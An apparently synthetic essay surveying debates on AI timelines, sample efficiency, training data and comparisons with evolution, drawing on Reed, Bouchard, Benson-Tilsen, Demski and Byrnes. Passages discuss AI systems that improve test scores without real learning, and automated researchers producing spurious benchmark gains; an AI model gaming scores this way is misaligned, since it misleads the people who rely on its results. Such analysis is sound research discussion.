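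Developers also buy practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and is graded. According to Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an engineer at one supplier, Mechanize, finds something that a leading model gets wrong, then spends about a week building an environment to correct that one failure. Reed argues that if RL taught skills that carried over widely, AI companies would have shown clearer evidence of it by now.

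This piecemeal work may be affordable. If each of 10,000 failures took an engineer a week to correct, the work would take about 200 engineer-years. At $500,000 a year per engineer, that is $100 million, which a large AI company could easily pay. It is harder to find the failures that matter and grade the results reliably, and hiring more engineers doesn't guarantee either.

Patel also sees evidence that data is important in how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch AI has reported that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel argues that rivals can train on a leading model's answers, but can't copy its training settings or design details that way. This is plausible, but researchers also publish their methods and move between companies, so fast imitation doesn't show that most of the progress comes from data.

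Robots still lack some physical skills despite heavy spending on data. Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work.

### Work that a laboratory can't rehearse

Reed thinks sample efficiency is the wrong thing to focus on for most jobs, because the necessary data doesn't exist. A learner that needs a thousand times fewer examples doesn't help if a company has no examples of the task. The internet contains plenty of writing about how to negotiate a deal or run a company, but hardly any records of each step people took and what happened next. He compares training on this writing to training the chess program AlphaZero on commentary instead of games. Programming is unusual because the code people publish is the work itself,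 which helps explain why AI has improved at it so quickly.

He doesn't think simulations can supply the missing practice either, for two reasons:

- Someone has to judge whether an attempt succeeded, and a laboratory can't do this well for work it doesn't understand. Even in programming, he says, the people who maintain real software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in existing programs.
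- Some information appears only when people make real choices. A simulator can't reveal whether customers will buy a new product if the customers themselves don't yet know.

The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He argues that an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at its tests while learning much less about the work those tests are supposed to represent. He expects very capable AI to come from companies using models across the economy and collecting data on the results.

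However, Reed's argument implies that fast learning is more valuable once a model starts work. A new manager also arrives without records of the decisions she'll have to make, and she learns from the first few. A model that learned equally fast could do the same, while a less sample-efficient one might need the results of thousands of expensive mistakes, which would be hard to collect if real experience is scarce.

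Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that automated researchers could develop such a learner, because they would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare methods. This seems too pessimistic. Researchers could remove most material about a field from a model's training data, then test how quickly different methods learned it. This would measure learning in a field the model hadn't practised, though it wouldn't reproduce an election or a market. Reed's objection to relying on simulated markets is harder to answer.

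### Bouchard's case against buying more data

Yarrow Bouchard goes further on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that general intelligence requires fast learning and that no amount of extra data can substitute for it. Bouchard therefore puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand.

Few skills have a collection of examples as large as internet text. Therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions because clients need privacy, so even trainees have few recordings to study. Suppose a trainee becomes competent after 1,000 sessions. A model that needed 100 times as many would require 100,000, which a large service might be able to collect with its clients' consent. A model that needed 100,000 times as many would require 100 million. So whether more data can compensate for lower sample efficiency in a given skill depends heavily on how many more examples a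 model needs than a person does, and nobody has measured this for most jobs.

Bouchard also argues that having a skill means being able to adapt when the situation changes. After AlphaStar reached StarCraft's top league, some leading players suspected that its win rate levelled off because opponents could learn its weaknesses by playing it repeatedly. AlphaStar couldn't learn theirs. Bouchard thinks that nearly every occupation involves this kind of change and that AI research involves more of it than most.

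More training can handle some changes. A new tax rule affects millions of people in the same way, so a developer can train a model on it once for all of them. But if a client changes her mind during a negotiation, the model has to adapt immediately, and there may never be another case like it. Bouchard's argument is convincing for work that consists mostly of such moments, but he doesn't show how much work is like that or rule out that better in-context learning will be enough.

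The claim that further scaling is physically impossible is weaker. Bouchard relies on Ord's estimate of the electricity needed for another large increase in RL, and that estimate assumes that the returns to RL stay about as poor as they were for OpenAI's early reasoning models.

The LessWrong essay rejects the idea that deep learning lacks a major ingredient. It predicts that learned world models, better use of past experience and ways to keep learning after release will close most of the gap, with the main drawback being more computation. These are reasonable candidates, but nobody has yet combined them in a system that can learn new professions as quickly as people do. Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that something fundamental is missing but draws very different conclusions about the risks, partly because of his wider view of how the brain works.

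### Automating AI research first

According to Patel, AI companies have a plan for jobs that require constant adaptation. They will first automate AI research, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. The plan works only if systems that learn inefficiently can find a more efficient way to learn.

Improving sample efficiency is in some respects a suitable problem for AI systems. AI research consists largely of programming, and AI companies can use their own daily work as training data. Progress on sample efficiency is also fairly easy to score, as in the Slowrun challenge. An automated researcher could try thousands of variations without waiting for customers.

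But a researcher also has to decide which question to investigate and whether a good score reflects a real improvement. Human researchers have already reported gains in data efficiency that disappeared when someone tuned the baseline properly. An automated researcher trained to improve the score could produce many more such results, which is the kind of failure Reed warns about. And if the answer requires an idea unlike those in existing papers, the system would have to do well at work it has no examples of.

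Patel leaves open whether such systems could solve the problem. Reed doubts that researchers have made much progress on it so far. Citing Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, he says models now get more ability from each FLOP mainly because of better training data, not better algorithms. If he is right, automated researchers couldn't simply continue an existing trend of algorithmic improvement.

The LessWrong essay suggests that superhuman programmers may arrive well before systems that keep lasting memories of their experience. If so, the plan would depend on whether excellent programming is enough to find a better way of learning.

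One way to test this would be to give automated researchers and human teams the same amount of computation and the same small training text, then judge their methods on learning tasks that neither group had seen. If the automated researchers found a method that also worked on those tasks, the companies' plan would look much more credible. If they improved only the published score, people would still have to find the better learner themselves.

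## Long search or dense signal: what evolution's success depended on

How soon people or automated researchers build a more efficient learner depends on how hard one is to find. As far as anyone knows, only evolution has found one, and it took hundreds of millions of years. One view is that the search had to be long because a capable mind depends on many separate discoveries. Another is that evolution was slow because it got so little information from each animal, so a method that gets more from each example can skip most of the search.

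*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) is a written debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both worry about the dangers of advanced AI. They set out to discuss whether AGI was likely by about 2030, and much of their disagreement was about what evolution had that AI developers lack.

### Why Benson-Tilsen expects a long search

Benson-Tilsen's argument has four steps:

1. A very capable mind needs many algorithmic ideas, meaning general principles of how to learn and think.
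2. Evolution found them through a long, wide search that varied many features of the brain and judged each design by the mind that grew from it.
3. People have few such ideas, and the performance of current models isn't strong evidence that they already contain the rest.
4. So nobody should be confident that AGI is only a few years away.

For the third step, he points out that models need far more data than people and do badly on truly new problems. A person who knew everything a language model knows could also do much more with it.

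He thinks researchers easily overestimate how much of an idea they have captured. A program that learns chess by playing copies of itself uses self-play, and in a sense so does a child. But a child's play has much more structure, so engineers who have built the chess program haven't yet captured what makes children's play so useful.

Benson-Tilsen's most specific claim is about timescales. Suppose a small genetic change affects how a brain learns and, over 20 years, produces a slightly more successful adult. Selection will favour the change whether it affects thoughts that last half a second, five minutes or five years, because selection acts on the whole life. AI researchers mostly judge their methods on tasks that are short, easy to score and similar to one another. They also test ideas in small training runs before paying for a large one, so they mainly fix problems that show up in small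 runs. He expects the resulting systems to be good at short tasks with clear answers and poor at work that develops over years.

Demski agreed with this part of the argument. The effect may be weaker than it sounds, since models trained mostly to predict the next token can already complete tasks that take people hours. But those tasks are still very short compared with 20 years of development.

### Why Demski expects a shorter one

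Demski once thought that language models might be unable to form human-like concepts and so have to memorise many cases where a person needs one rule. The BabyLM contest changed his mind because, by his account, its models reach roughly GPT-2's level when trained on about as many words as a child encounters. Benson-Tilsen replied that this is still much worse than current models. Demski answered that the BabyLM teams had small budgets and that a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level.

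Later experiments offer little support for this. With almost no limit on computation, the best method for training on limited data worked as well as having about 13 times as much text, which is far too little to close the gap between what a child reads and what GPT-4 was trained on. Demski also expects larger models to generalise better, but under the Chinchilla formula even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data.

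He has a better argument from the record of AI companies, which have changed their methods when the old ones reached a limit. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can write down in large quantities. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained on people's ratings of answers. This raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, even if they couldn't have written it. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1, which it trained by RL on problems with checkable answers. For those problems, the limit is whatever a program can test, which may be far beyond human ability.

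Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI will keep advancing, but doubts that current ideas are enough to reach general intelligence. He imagines someone who sees carriages pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight, and predicts that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. People did build much more powerful vehicles, but they needed several new technologies.

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live version of the debate, compared the companies' approach to whack-a-mole because researchers fix weaknesses one at a time without removing what causes them. Demski answered that AI researchers can always try again when they miss, and that better models will help them work faster.

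He also thinks that many useful ideas already exist and nobody has had time to build them. A professor's plan for an artificial mind might take 30 years of graduate students' work. If AI programmers could do that work in weeks, researchers could test thousands of neglected ideas and combine the ones that work. Benson-Tilsen doubts that such help would more than double the pace, because most researchers have the kind of idea he means once in a lifetime or never.

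By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of strongly superhuman AI by 2030 from 50 or 60% to about 30%. Companies had changed methods about once every two years, which left time for only one or two more changes before growth in computation was likely to slow. He put the chance that larger training runs alone would be enough at no more than 10%, even if they grew another 568-fold.

Benson-Tilsen granted that models have a little of the flexible intelligence people use on new problems, and that AI tools speed up research somewhat, but he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at around 1% or lower. He also expected people to find the missing ideas about a million times faster than evolution did. At that rate, the 600 million years since the first animals would correspond to 600 years of human research, and the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split would correspond to six.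 Which period to use depends on which ideas are still missing, and he couldn't list them.

The main weakness of his case is that it doesn't estimate how many ideas are missing. Without that estimate, the argument supports uncertainty about when general intelligence will arrive, but not the claim that it is far off. Demski objected that the same reasoning would have implied that bridges were a long way off, even with engineers trying to build them.

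### Two meanings of a rich signal

Benson-Tilsen calls evolution's feedback signal very rich because the feedback reflected the whole outcome that matters, namely how an animal's entire life had gone. Feedback can also be called rich when it supplies many bits at each step, which evolution's did not. His claim is therefore consistent with the usual point that natural selection gets almost no information from any one animal.

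| Process | Number of steps | Feedback per step | What determines the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution since the first neurons | Hundreds of millions of generations | From one bit to a few thousand, for a whole population | How many offspring an animal leaves in its whole life |
| A childhood, to age 18 | 380 million waking seconds | Unknown, but the eyes alone send about 12 million bits of raw input | What happens next, and innate rewards such as food and company |
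| Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion predictions | About 3 bits | The next token |
| RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million attempts | At most 1 bit | Whether the final answer is right |
| AI research | Unknown number of experiments | Test scores and error curves | Mostly how a model performs soon after training |

The number of generations is based on an average generation length of one or two years. The 3 bits per token is Ord's estimate, and the upper figure for evolution comes from MacKay's idealised model of a sexually reproducing population.

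The number of bits is a poor measure of what a search has achieved. At 3 bits per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining supplied about 10¹⁴ bits, 16,000 times as many as the human genome can hold. But the genome helps to build a brain that can learn a trade from a few months of practice, which no trained model can yet do reliably.

Comparing evolution with a single training run is also misleading. Evolution selected how brains learn, and researchers choose how networks learn, so the research field as a whole is the closer counterpart to evolution. A training run, like a childhood, takes place under a learning rule that has already been chosen. Benson-Tilsen's claim is about the research field, so showing that gradient descent gets more bits than natural selection doesn't refute it. To refute it, a training run would have to discover a new and better way of learning.

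Developers could try to select learners by whole outcomes, as evolution did, but this takes a great deal of computation. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by age 18. At that rate, the computation xAI used to train Grok 4 could raise about 800 learners to age 18 and compare them. If the human line had ten million members in every generation since it split from the chimpanzees, evolution selected among about 2.4 trillion individuals.

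Engineers wouldn't need as many candidates, because they can design each one deliberately and measure how well it learns. Nobody knows whether a test lasting a few weeks would reveal most of what matters about a learner. Benson-Tilsen's argument depends on the possibility that some important differences between learners take years to appear.

### How dense feedback could replace a long search

The number of bits gained per step still makes an enormous difference to how long a search takes. Suppose a network has a billion parameters and a program has to find which way to move each one. It could change them one at a time and repeat the same prediction after each change, a billion times in all. Gradient descent finds the direction for all of them at once, with about twice as much computation as the prediction itself.

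Evolution tests many mutations at once, so it is faster than changing one parameter at a time, but how many offspring an animal has doesn't show which of its genes helped. Demski weakens his own side by claiming that genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, do about as well as deep learning when people put in similar ingenuity and computing power. That claim is hard to believe for networks with billions of parameters.

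Human writing shortens the search further because it contains the results of earlier searches. Mathematicians took centuries to develop calculus, but a textbook can explain it in a few hundred pages, and a model that trains on the textbook doesn't have to repeat their work. Genes can't pass on what an animal learns in its lifetime, so that knowledge is lost when the animal dies unless others have copied it.

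Predicting the next token can also teach more than the task suggests. To predict the last line of a proof reliably, a model has to follow the argument, and to predict the output of a program, it has to work out what the program does.

Together, these points make a strong case that AI developers don't need as much time or as large a population as evolution had. They are also consistent with Yudkowsky's objection to the 2020 forecast, where he argued that the amount of computation evolution used doesn't show how much a better method would need.

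However, gradient descent requires a score that a computer can calculate and trace back to each parameter. No one can calculate such a score for how a learning rule affects a scientist's work 20 years later. Dense feedback is easy to get for predicting the next word, but much harder for the quality of a long education. Developers can get many bits of feedback per step or a judgement of the whole outcome, but so far they have no easy way to get both.

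### What human writing leaves out

Benson-Tilsen doubts that text contains the most important part of human thinking. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and rarely describe their false starts, their half-formed analogies or the habits that led them to drop bad ideas quickly. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they worked, but even they couldn't observe most of what their minds were doing. A model trained on published results may learn to produce similar results without learning how to discover new ones.

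Benson-Tilsen also argues that a child largely works out for herself what a chair is and later attaches the word to it, whereas a language model starts with other people's words. Demski replied by citing an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a model on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write the function's code, which appeared nowhere in that training. Demski sees this as a small sign that models can form ideas by induction. Benson-Tilsen thinks the model only attached a new name to pieces it already had.

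In his better reply, Demski expects a model that practises proving theorems through RL to improve its written reasoning and eventually to invent new abstractions while it works. RL rewards reasoning that leads to a correct proof, whether or not anyone has written down anything like it, so missing records don't prevent a model from rediscovering how to think.

This answers Benson-Tilsen's claim about text, but only for problems with checkable answers. Grading the proof of a single theorem is unlikely to reward a habit of thought whose benefits take years of research to appear.

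### Byrnes's case for training on a gaming computer

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen that current methods lack something important, but he expects it to be fairly simple. He views the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as roughly 100 million similar units that all run one learning algorithm and start with mostly random connections. The genome is small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees' ancestors and us. Yet with that one design people took up farming, did science and built rockets. If he is right, evolution's long search ended in an algorithm that a small group of people could discover.

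In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes explicitly rejects the view that evolution filled the brain with fine-tuned machinery, as if it had trained on millions of lifetimes. He thinks a small team could find the necessary settings and network design by trial and error. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. His estimate goes roughly as follows:

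1. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ signals pass through the brain's synapses each second.
2. Each signal corresponds to about one FLOP, so 10¹⁴ FLOP per second should be more than enough.
3. A program that implements the brain's algorithm directly, without imitating neurons, might need about 100 times less.
4. The brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

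Step 3 rests on an analogy. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far longer. Byrnes says he gives the factor of 100 "without justification".

He has since made the stronger guess that one gaming card would be enough to train such an AI from scratch, which depends heavily on the unjustified factor. An RTX 4090 performs roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the algorithm needs all of that to run at human speed, 18 years of experience will take 18 years. If it needs a hundredth of that, the card can process the 18 years in 66 days. With Cotra's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and no such saving, the training would take 180 years.

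The 66-day version takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while DeepMind's Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³. This ratio matches another statement by Byrnes, that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022.

### The reply that efficiency takes computation

The LessWrong essay that argues against Byrnes says a single discovery is unlikely to greatly reduce both the data and the computation needed for training. Most known ways to learn from less data use more computation on each example, whether by practising inside a world model, replaying old experience, writing new training text or using a larger network. The essay predicts that training a human-level AI will need at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming card can supply, although the finished system might run on one.

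The essay also doubts that the brain has a much better way of adjusting its connections than gradient descent. The brain's learning rule has to work with slow, noisy, mostly local signals, while a computer can send precise corrections through a whole network. Adam, a standard version of gradient descent, is still widely used after more than a decade, even though researchers have proposed many replacements.

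This is good evidence about known methods but weaker evidence about undiscovered ones. The brain only partly supports the essay. It performs far more computation per word than a language model does in training, which fits the essay's main point, but its total computation by age 18 is still only about 1/800 of what was used to train Grok 4. So a learner can use less data and less total computation than current training does, at least if an earlier search has already designed it.

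Byrnes's critics also ask why no one has found such a powerful algorithm. One commenter notes that several rival network designs match the transformer but don't clearly beat it, which suggests that they all face the same limit. Another answers that the limit might come from an approach these designs share. Byrnes compares the missing algorithm to a hard mathematical proof, which can be short and still take generations to find. Current results don't rule this out, but his confidence that the algorithm is short comes from his reading of neuroscience, and neuroscientists don't agree on how the cortex works.

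### Whether pretraining plays evolution's part

Leading AI researchers disagree about whether pretraining gives a model what evolution gave people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, discussed the question with Patel in October 2025. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate people's writing instead of running anything like evolution.

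Karpathy nevertheless calls pretraining "crappy evolution". Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* explains that he means a practical way to give a model built-in knowledge and intelligence. Patel objected that evolution had very little DNA to work with, so it passed on something closer to a way of learning. Zvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy agreed that DNA must contain learning algorithms, but said that his goal is to make useful systems and that imitation is what engineers know how to do.

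In the same interview, Karpathy distinguished the facts a model picks up in pretraining from the general circuits it develops, such as those for in-context learning. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts, and he would like to keep mainly the circuits. On this view, pretraining does part of what evolution did, but it mixes a learning algorithm with an enormous amount of memorised material.

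Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (RL), rejects imitation as the foundation for intelligence. He told Patel in September 2025 that animals learn from the consequences of their actions, and that a system which only predicts text has no real goal to judge itself against. Karpathy replied that animals start with a great deal that evolution provided and use RL mostly for things like motor skills. Zvi thinks people use RL for intellectual tasks too.

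Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on the podcast in February 2026 that pretraining and RL fall somewhere between human evolution and human learning, since a model starts from random parameters and a brain doesn't. If so, a model needs so much text partly because it starts with nothing.

Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, had told Patel in November 2025 that he doubted evolution explained the whole gap. Evolution may have prepared people well for seeing and moving, but they also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He takes this as a sign that people have a better general method of learning. But evolution could have supplied that method too, as Patel says it did.

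The comparison with evolution therefore depends mostly on how general in-context learning can become. If it develops into a general way of acquiring skills, pretraining will have produced a learner as well as a body of knowledge, and dense feedback will have done in months what took natural selection hundreds of millions of years. If it remains limited to tasks that fit in a prompt and resemble the training data, researchers will still need another way to produce such a learner.

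### What each side predicts

Benson-Tilsen made three predictions about what language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- They wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those people invent.
- They wouldn't do insightful science on their own.
- They wouldn't match the models of 2025 with 300 times less training data.

Proofs of existing conjectures don't settle the first prediction, because he asked for new concepts. The last prediction is easier to check. Open models at the time had typically trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and a 300th of that is 50 billion. HRM-Text used only 40 billion different tokens. But it is much weaker than the best models of 2025, and it learned partly from larger models' answers.

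Benson-Tilsen later said that 1,000 or 3,000 times might have been a better threshold. He had in mind a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by age 40. At one novel a week, the training data would come to about 2.5 billion tokens, roughly the amount at which in-context learning begins to appear with current methods. He would be surprised if such a model performed like GPT-4, but that result would shorten his timelines only somewhat. A model that independently invented interesting concepts would change his mind much more.

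Companies can't keep increasing their spending at the recent rate much beyond 2030, so Demski thinks that if strongly superhuman AI hasn't arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in each later year will be far lower. Benson-Tilsen finds such a sharp drop hard to justify, because a new idea can take years to develop and may lead to others.

Byrnes predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He expects a different kind of AI to do so, and to appear suddenly because it will need so little computation. Monitoring data centres would then give governments little control over it. The LessWrong essay predicts uneven progress, with each gain in sample efficiency requiring more computation, so controlling large collections of chips would still matter.
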